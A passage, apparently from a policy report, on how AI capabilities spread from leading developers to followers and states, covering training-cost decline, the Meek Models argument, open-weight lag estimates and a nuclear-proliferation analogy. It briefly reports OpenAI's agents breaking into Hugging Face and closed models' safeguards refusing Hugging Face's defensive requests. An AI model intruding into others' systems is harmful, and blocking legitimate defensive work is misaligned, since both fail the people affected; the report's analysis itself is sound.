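| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

A follower's wait depends on how fast others can catch up with an existing result. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier and suggests that catching up may be faster, partly because followers know the result is possible and can train on data that the leader's model produced. The threefold rate leaves out these advantages and every improvement made after pre-training, so it is probably too low for this purpose. The sixtyfold rate depends too much on a few steep lines. For a follower with one per cent of the leader's budget, one and a half to two years seems the most defensible estimate.

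Officials may be assuming a longer wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study, which implies a wait of 2.2 to 4.4 years.

### Why leaders may stay ahead

The improvements that let a follower match an old model also help the leader build a better one. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large investor has developed further capabilities that the other two lack.

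If this is right, a few rich developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability. They will also have better models than most attackers for a while, and can use them to build defences. Specialised systems can be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, released the same year.

Leaders' budgets have also grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, around twenty times as much as GPT-3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year. If that growth continued and algorithms improved 6 times a year, the $5 million follower would match the original model after 2.2 years. By then the leader would be training with about 1,500 times as much *effective compute* (compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic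 efficiency).

Companies spend more on training as it gets cheaper. In an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch AI explains that an algorithm that also works at the largest scale makes large training runs more rewarding, which gives companies a reason to pay for bigger ones. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. The essay also describes how this growth could end. Computing's share of GDP grew until about 2000 and then declined, possibly because most customers had the machines they needed. If AI customers eventually get little use from a better model, leaders may save their money instead of paying for larger training runs, and followers will catch up.

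### The Meek Models argument

Pilz and colleagues accept that a leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will shrink the leader's advantage in much the same way for language models in general. A "meek" model is one trained on a small, constant budget.

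Their argument uses a measure called loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute $E$ according to

$$L = A E^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and $\alpha$ is about 0.155. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the remaining distance to the floor, so the absolute gains keep getting smaller.

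Hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, by yearly factors $g_h = 1.4$ and $g_a = 2.8$ in the paper. The leader also increases its spending by a factor $g_i = 3.57$ every year. If both developers start with effective compute $E_0$, the gap between them after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L = A E_0^{-\alpha}\left[(g_h g_a)^{-\alpha t} - (g_h g_a g_i)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, but the leader's term shrinks faster, so the gap grows at first and then closes. With these numbers and a starting budget of $1,000, the gap peaks after a little over three years. After ten years it is less than half its peak size, although the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer.

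The timing of the peak depends on the assumptions. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it comes after about a decade. In the headline of its research brief on the paper, *AI* (2026), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy claims that low-budget models "could soon match" expensive ones. That claim is stronger than the equations support, since they still show a substantial gap after ten years.

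Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real test scores, but they call the data inconclusive. The best models within a fixed price range for users were catching up with the best models overall. But the gap between the best models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training cost, and the best models overall was constant or growing.

They also doubt a more basic assumption of the argument, that all models are learning to predict the same body of human text, which contains a limited number of skills. A model that practises tasks and learns from its own attempts has no such fixed target. Z.ai used this kind of training to teach GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so the assumption is weakest for some of the capabilities that worry governments most.

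### Abilities with and without a ceiling

A year later, a group including all three authors narrowed the claim considerably in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that cheap models converge on expensive ones whenever the measure of performance has an upper limit, as a percentage score does. Without an upper limit, and given reasonably regular growth, they converge only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow, since squaring compute adds only about 0.7 to this quantity.

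A cheap model can nearly catch up with an expensive one on one measure and still lag well behind on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. The cheap model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the expensive one 99.9 per cent. They score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the cheap model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the expensive one a task of about 690. A programmer who checks the model's work after every step would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave it alone for a day would notice immediately.

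The right measure for a dangerous capability depends on how it causes harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A better model adds little to that danger, and cheaper models will eventually cross the same threshold. But the number of targets an attacker can hit, or the ability to adapt to active defenders, may keep increasing as models improve, so a leading developer could keep its advantage in those areas.

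The equations behind the Meek Models argument predict that the gap between expensive and cheap models will widen before it closes, so a widening gap today would not refute the argument. Better evidence would come from training a model every year on the same fixed budget and comparing it with the best model of the day. The tests would have to measure something that matters in practice, such as the length of task a model can finish, and include skills that models learn through practice. If the cheap model kept falling further behind on these tests long after the gap was predicted to peak, Pilz and colleagues would look right about leaders. Revenue is also informative, because if larger models stop earning back their cost, leaders will stop increasing their budgets and the gap in compute may shrink.

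Both sides accept the access effect, so the waiting-time formula applies whichever side is right. They disagree about whether the leader will still have a much better model when the follower can afford the capability. The disagreement matters most for plans that rely on advanced models to defend against attackers with older ones.

### Where the cost model breaks down

The formula uses a single value of $g$ for all developers, but some improvements help only those with a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several improvements on small language models. Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5. Others that large developers rely on did nothing or made the small models worse. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is one of the improvements that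 need scale, and the paper estimates from published results that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. Josephson (2025), writing about the same project in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, thinks improvements that need scale may account for about 99 per cent of the total gain so far.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and by a factor of 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolated to $10^{23}$ operations, the combined reduction from the transformer and later changes exceeds a factor of 20,000. Most of this comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. The exact figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation goes about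 five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

If this is broadly correct, individuals will wait longer than the formula predicts. The effect on small companies is probably weaker, because at the price Gundlach and colleagues assume, about $10^{17}$ operations per dollar, five million dollars buys $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, enough to benefit from both changes. Progress might also slow for everyone if the leaders stopped building larger models, because some of the apparent improvement in algorithms has come from using the same few algorithms at a larger scale.

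Secrecy can also delay followers. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. If followers learn of every advance a year late and algorithms improve sixfold a year, they wait about ten months longer to afford a capability. Some leaders also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than followers can buy.

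The formula also leaves out every cost except training compute. The reviewer at Epoch AI suspects that much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Skilled researchers are also scarce. Suppose the follower with a $5 million budget must spend $2 million on data and staff, and that this cost does not fall. That leaves $3 million for compute, which lengthens the wait from 2.2 to 2.4 years if algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year. If data and staff cost $5 million or more, the follower could never train the model, however cheap compute became.

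Training cost is also a poor guide to abilities that depend on how much compute a model uses when it runs. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they can work for longer. A follower may therefore reach a capability sooner by training a weaker model and running it for longer to make up some of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of at least 9 each year, so this option is quickly getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, which almost anyone could afford, but a thousand attempts at that price would still cost $168,000.

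All these estimates apply to a developer that trains its own model. A follower can avoid most or all of the training cost if the leader publishes its model's weights, if somebody steals them, or if the follower distils the model. Rising efficiency also weakens compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold has to come down as dangerous models need less compute to train.

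## How AI capabilities pass from one developer to others

A follower can avoid some of the leader's costs by using open or stolen weights, distilling a model, paying for access to one, reading published research or hiring the leader's staff. These channels differ in what the follower gets and whether anyone can later take it away.

### Published and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the finished model, including abilities the developer never tested for, and adapt it to new tasks. The transfer takes only as long as the download. Defenders can benefit as well as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used Z.ai's GLM, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the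 research firm RedMonk.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Nobody can recall published weights, but the developer can attach licence terms to them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI requires certain businesses to sign a separate agreement if they host Kimi K3 for others, but exempts internal use. Such terms affect cloud companies much more than criminals. A developer can also keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark after years of publishing its Llama models.

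Theft gives the thief the same files, but usually benefits fewer people, because a government or gang that steals a frontier model has good reason to keep it to itself. The thief's lag behind the developer drops to zero that day, but comparisons of published models will not show this. Because the thief does not get the training data or the staff, it falls behind again unless it steals the next model too. The victim cannot get the copy back and may not know it exists, so outsiders have little evidence of how often models are stolen. A private copy can also become public quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

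### Paid access and distillation

Customers who pay for access can use a model's output as early as the day of release, but they don't get the model itself. This access has become cheap. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens of output in early 2023 (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many benchmarks, costs about a fifteenth of that. Paid access is also the only channel that a developer can later close, though customers keep whatever the model has already produced, such as a working program or a list of flaws in somebody's network.

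Those outputs can also serve as training data for distillation. The follower acquires skills that show up in the answers it collects, but it needs its own model, chips and staff. Collecting answers and training on them can take weeks or months. Closing the follower's accounts stops further collection, but the follower keeps the answers it has and the model it trained on them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a developer relies on distillation. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Legal remedies are also weak. According to @IT, model companies object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

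The companies have therefore turned to technical defences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its protections in October 2026, and that developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which leaves followers less to learn from. Fear of distillation is also one reason leading US developers keep even their older models closed, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Those developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Institute would limit the exemption to companies that regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk evaluations.

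### Published research and movement of staff

A research paper gives other developers a method, which they can use only if they have the necessary skill and compute. Once they have read the paper, nobody can withdraw the method. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later.

Sometimes a developer can reproduce a capability knowing little more than that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with the same kind of ability. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training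 method, so other developers could use it without repeating all of the company's experiments.

Staff who change employers take knowledge with them that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. This mostly benefits organisations that can afford to hire them and pay for compute. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. California, where both companies are based, voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an employer can sue over stolen files but usually cannot stop researchers from taking what they remember to a rival.

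Followers often use several channels at once, so the time they take to catch up does not show how much each one contributed.

### The five pathways of 2024

In mid-2024 the main rules for advanced AI were based on the assumption that dangerous models need enormous data centres. Kembery (2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm in a Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. It suited regulators for the same reasons that compute thresholds had in 2023, and because chips are physical objects that governments can track. The dissertation describes five pathways that could undermine this approach: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models. These can reinforce one another. For example, somebody might download a small open-weight model and augment it.

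The case for small models was that training would become cheap enough for many more people. Kembery cited a projection that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years. That is about a fourfold drop each year, close to the slowest rate researchers have estimated since.

Puri supports this part of the argument with benchmark results for more than 5,000 open-weight models, which show that the number of parameters a model needed to average 35 per cent across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The paper defines *low-compute models* as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar finding from August 2025, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

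Puri then estimated the computing power needed for digital attacks such as disinformation campaigns, email scams and voice-cloning fraud, using past cases to set their scale. Most of the estimates fell within the limits of a single chip that US export controls did not cover. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimates. Puri acknowledges that it is still unproven whether models this small would do the work well enough. The simulation is stronger evidence against lowering compute limits to stop such attacks, because ordinary work such as protein research and training recommendation systems needed more compute than any of them. A limit low enough to block the attacks would disrupt universities and businesses first.

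Regulators miss a hidden model because it falls below a compute threshold, its developer does not report it, or it comes from another country. There is good evidence that the first of these happens. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold. GPT-4 is above the threshold, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

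Models from other countries have also spread widely, but openly. According to figures @IT cites, the Chinese share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share of the whole market is probably lower. These models were easy for regulators to notice, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, but the number of capable models that go unreported is unknown.

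Augmentation means getting more out of an existing model through better instructions, extra tools or further training. The evidence for it has grown stronger. The Decoder reports a test by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The model was the same in both measurements. A safety test that allows few tokens can therefore miss much of what a later user will get from the same model.

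Decentralised training, in which many scattered machines share the work, is the weakest of the five so far. Kembery acknowledged that such networks were tiny in 2024. One of them, Akash, offered 85 advanced chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model it had trained on machines in several countries. By a standard rule of thumb, the training took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a hundredth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The companies behind the leading open-weight models of 2026 train in conventional data centres.

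The open-weight pathway has developed much as the dissertation expected, though with different companies in the lead. Kembery thought that Meta's Llama 405B might become the first open-weight model to lead the frontier. Open-weight models have stayed behind the frontier, and most of the best ones now come from China. But they have become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

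### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to take the best open-weight model and find out how long ago closed models were equally good. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the ECI. Since the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated the open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If $m_d$ is the best open model on day $d$, and $c_t$ the best closed model on an earlier date $t$, then

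$$\text{lag}(d) = d - \max\{t : \Pr(m_d \text{ scores higher than } c_t) \geq 0.05\}$$

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed models by an average of four months. The average rose to six months when it required the best estimate of the open model's capability to be higher than the closed model's.

The choice of test affects the estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025, so on the stricter test it was at least five months behind. The main test may count the two models as equal because the margins of error on their scores overlap widely, and that would make the lag shorter.

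Individual writers have also made estimates, for example in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The table compares these with the main institutional estimates.

| Source | What it compared with earlier closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models on the ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
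| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on the ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
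| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All these estimates measure how old the closed models are that today's open ones can match. A defender wants to know when open models will match today's best closed one, and the two figures can differ greatly after a sudden jump at the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but yaroslavvb points out that the best closed model was already at 60. Tom's Hardware gives a wider gap of 18 points for late 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Nobody will know how long open-weight models take to reach 65 until one does.

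### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model matched one released five months earlier. On AISI's simulated network attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. AISI therefore warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

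Other developers may take longer to catch up on long tasks, because these depend on reliability as well as knowledge. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, used a set of long cyber tasks on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so later that year. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic cyber knowledge than with keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks.

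Some estimates may be too low because developers tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private one, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. But PortBench is also harder, and a hard test separates models that look similar on an easy one, so these results do not prove that Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 to the public test.

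The length of a lag also depends on who needs to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take up 2,800 gigabytes, while a top gaming card in 2025 had 32 gigabytes of memory. @IT calls running it locally unrealistic, and CAISI used data-centre chips for the smaller GLM-5.2. A company that rents servers can use such a model within days of its release. Someone who wants to work entirely on a home computer may have to wait up to a year for a similarly capable small model, if the 2025 finding still holds. For many purposes, though, they could easily rent a server or pay a hosting company instead.

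The start and end dates of these comparisons are also debatable. Most start when a closed model becomes public, but developers may use their best models internally first or never release them, which Epoch AI gives as a second reason why its figure may be too low. It makes sense to count Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, as a frontier model for judging when a dangerous ability first existed, but not for comparing what customers can buy. The end date can be unclear because a developer may announce an open-weight model before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 during such a gap, which Moonshot AI planned to keep to 11 days. RedMonk finds that these delays are getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons and less often for safety checks.

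It is hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI's estimate of their lag on cyber tasks fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of their general lag rose from three months to four. Barry's later cyber estimate is near the top of AISI's range, but it uses a different set of tests. The newest figure, Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not suggest that the lag is growing.

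Tom's Hardware nonetheless suggests that the gap could reach nine months if defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back. That is conjecture, and even a nine-month lag in 2027 would not show that distillation had kept Chinese developers close before, because a shortage of chips could also explain the lag. The US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips.

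## How states obtain and adopt AI

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon a government could download a given capability. Its armed forces, ministries and companies may take longer to make good use of it, because that also depends on money, skills and established ways of working, which usually change more slowly than the models do.

### Cost and organisational change

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, so at first it valued the carrier mainly for planes that could act as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

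The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to illustrate his adoption-capacity theory. The theory predicts how quickly a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, based on its cost and how much an organisation must change to use it. The cost depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether commercial demand drives the technology. The organisation must change a lot if the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich powers, while cheap ones that require upheaval give smaller or newer militaries a chance to overtake them.

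Horowitz distinguishes training AI, which needs a lot of hardware, from the finished program, which spreads easily. He considers two possible futures. If militaries can use much the same AI as businesses, it will spread quickly and the first adopter will gain little. If the most important uses need purely military research, or if computing power stays too expensive for most countries, the first adopter will keep its advantage for longer.

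Cyber operations have so far followed the first path, since a model that finds software flaws for a company can also find them for an army. Drone swarms may follow the second, because military swarms, unlike commercial ones, have to adapt when an enemy shoots down some of their drones.

A use of AI is also easier to adopt when it disrupts the organisation less. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten anyone's career. By contrast, the US military did not fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance.

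The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because it is hard to measure whether an organisation can change until it has tried to. Horowitz himself raises this problem with arguments based on military culture. He also designed the theory for major innovations that militaries had already worked out how to use, and AI was not one of these in 2018.

### Broad use across the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies national power over decades. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. In an interview with The Wire China about the book, he says that political leaders are concentrating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies.

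Ding argues that most of the benefit a country gets from a new technology comes after its invention, as ordinary firms across the economy learn to use it. Countries that train large numbers of competent engineers therefore do better than countries with a few brilliant laboratories. This differs from the common view that a country becomes powerful by inventing a technology and dominating the industry that sells it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering.

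Whether AI will follow this pattern is uncertain. It could spread faster than electricity if models can do much of the engineering work needed to install them. If the best models also speed up research on their successors, being first may matter more than it did for earlier technologies.

Measures of national AI capacity mostly count what a country has available, which is only part of what either theory needs. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared an index of AI readiness for 193 governments with four other sources, covering areas such as broadband access and digital public services. The measures were largely consistent and showed capable states in many regions, although a few firms and countries control advanced chips and large cloud services. The researchers also found that the effects of adopting a national AI strategy were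 small and statistically uncertain. They therefore treat readiness as potential that a country may or may not use.

### A middle power downloads a model

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has a modern economy, a 60-person military cyber unit and no frontier AI developer. In September 2026 it downloads GLM-5.3. The software is free, and the servers to run it cost very little relative to a defence budget, so the financial barrier Horowitz describes has almost disappeared.

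The organisational barrier depends on what the country wants the model to do. The cyber unit already looks for flaws and writes exploits by hand. A model would speed up that work without threatening anyone's rank, so the unit could be using it within months. Letting the model defend military networks on its own is harder. Commanders would have to stop approving each step, lawyers would have to settle who is responsible if the model breaks into a neighbour's system by mistake, and the army would need to promote people who understand both operations and AI. The country still has a reason to try. Horowitz expects wealthy states with small populations to be especially interested in replacing soldiers with machines.

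Ding's argument is relevant to the country's hospitals, banks and water companies. They can download GLM-5.3 too, but each needs somebody who can check its findings and repair the systems. If few of them have such a person, the download improves the country's ability to attack but leaves it just as exposed to neighbours that have the same model. Sixty people may be enough for an attack, but defence requires competent staff in thousands of organisations. Offensive use may therefore spread between states faster than defensive use.

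The country's government may also decide not to attack anyone. Predicting what states will do with a capability requires judging what they want, and forecasters of nuclear weapons often got this wrong.

### What the nuclear forecasts predicted

From 1957, US intelligence agencies regularly estimated which countries might build nuclear weapons next. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) compares these estimates, and those of independent experts, with what happened. In an October 1960 debate with Richard Nixon, John F. Kennedy claimed that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003).

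In *The President's News Conference* (21 March 1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of the existing four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memorandum naming eight countries that might acquire the bomb within a decade.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
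|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build weapons within ten years from their own resources | Only France did |
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nations with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | Five had tested a weapon |
| McNamara, February 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel might acquire weapons within a decade | China and, by most accounts, Israel did; India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built weapons later |
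| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six by 1970 and seven by 1975, counting Israel and India |

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

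American intelligence agencies were better at identifying which states might build a nuclear bomb than at predicting when they would. Every state that eventually built one had appeared on some list of suspects. But five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The agencies also expected China to use plutonium in its first test, but it used enriched uranium. In 1964, they gave better than even odds that India would build a bomb, but wrongly judged that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build one, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

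### Why the counts were too high

Yusuf blames the early overestimates partly on the belief that technology drives proliferation. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technical and industrial strength to judge which countries could build a nuclear bomb. It concluded that 12 countries could each make a few weapons within five years. Most of these countries had the ability but chose not to build any.

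McNamara's memorandum distinguished ability from desire and rated the motivation of most candidates as low or unclear. Kennedy left this out at his press conference, and Yusuf thinks the omission increased the alarm among independent experts. Yusuf's own summary has an omission too. He writes that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but leaves out the condition that American efforts had to fail first.

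Cost does little to explain why so few countries built a bomb. McNamara expected nuclear weapons to become two to five times cheaper to produce. The National Security Archive (2005) describes a 1963 estimate in which the ability to make two weapons a year was relatively cheap. Long-range missiles and bombers cost far more, which helps explain why new nuclear powers did not match the superpowers, but a country could build a bomb without them.

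There is better evidence that alliances discourage states from building nuclear weapons. In 1960 US intelligence agencies argued that European allies would go without their own bombs as long as American protection was credible. In their 1964 estimate, they also judged West Germany and Japan unlikely to build one. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* lists agreements with allies among the reasons for West Germany and domestic opposition among those for Japan. In the 1970s the United States used its influence over South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. But Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and neutral Sweden gave up its programme after a long domestic debate.

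Historians disagree more about the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Its inspections made secret programmes harder to run and reassured neighbours. But states that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, so low proliferation among members does not prove that the treaty caused it.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have kept up a biased reading of nuclear history since the 1960s, and that this has limited the policies governments consider. Studying only the states that built nuclear weapons cannot show why other states go without them.

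The evidence best supports a combination of alliances, domestic politics and forecasts that assumed countries able to build a bomb intended to build one. The treaty probably helped, but it cannot explain why Kennedy's 1960 prediction failed, because its deadline passed three and a half years before the treaty opened for signature. The prediction was too high, unless by "a nuclear capacity" he meant only the ability to build a bomb.

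### Forecasts that prompt their own prevention

Kennedy gave his 1963 warning when asked whether a nuclear test ban was still possible, to explain why he kept trying for one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban less than five months later. After China's 1964 nuclear test, a committee appointed by President Johnson studied how to stop further proliferation. The committee thought a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. If such efforts worked, the small number of nuclear states today does not prove that Kennedy was wrong.

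The difficulty can be put in a short equation. Let $F$ be the number of nuclear states forecast for a world without new policies, $N_0$ the number there would really have been in that world, and $N_1$ the number there turned out to be. Then

$$F - N_1 = (F - N_0) + (N_0 - N_1)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error and the second is the effect of the policies. Only the left side can be observed, because nobody can count $N_0$. Kennedy's upper figure for 1975 was 20 states, and the actual number was seven. The difference of thirteen could be due to forecasting error, the policies, or any combination of the two.

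The histories of individual countries help to separate forecasting errors from successful prevention. Canada never seriously wanted a bomb, so including it in a forecast was a mistake. South Korea and Taiwan began programmes and stopped under foreign pressure, so prevention deserves some credit there. Neither was among the eight countries in McNamara's 1963 forecast, which means that some of the clearest successes of prevention were in places where it had not predicted a bomb.

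Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge later by stating what they expect with and without a given policy, and by including some early events that the policy could not yet affect. Otherwise, a government that uses a forecast to justify a rule can claim success whether or not the forecast was accurate.

### Chip controls and the Diffusion Rule

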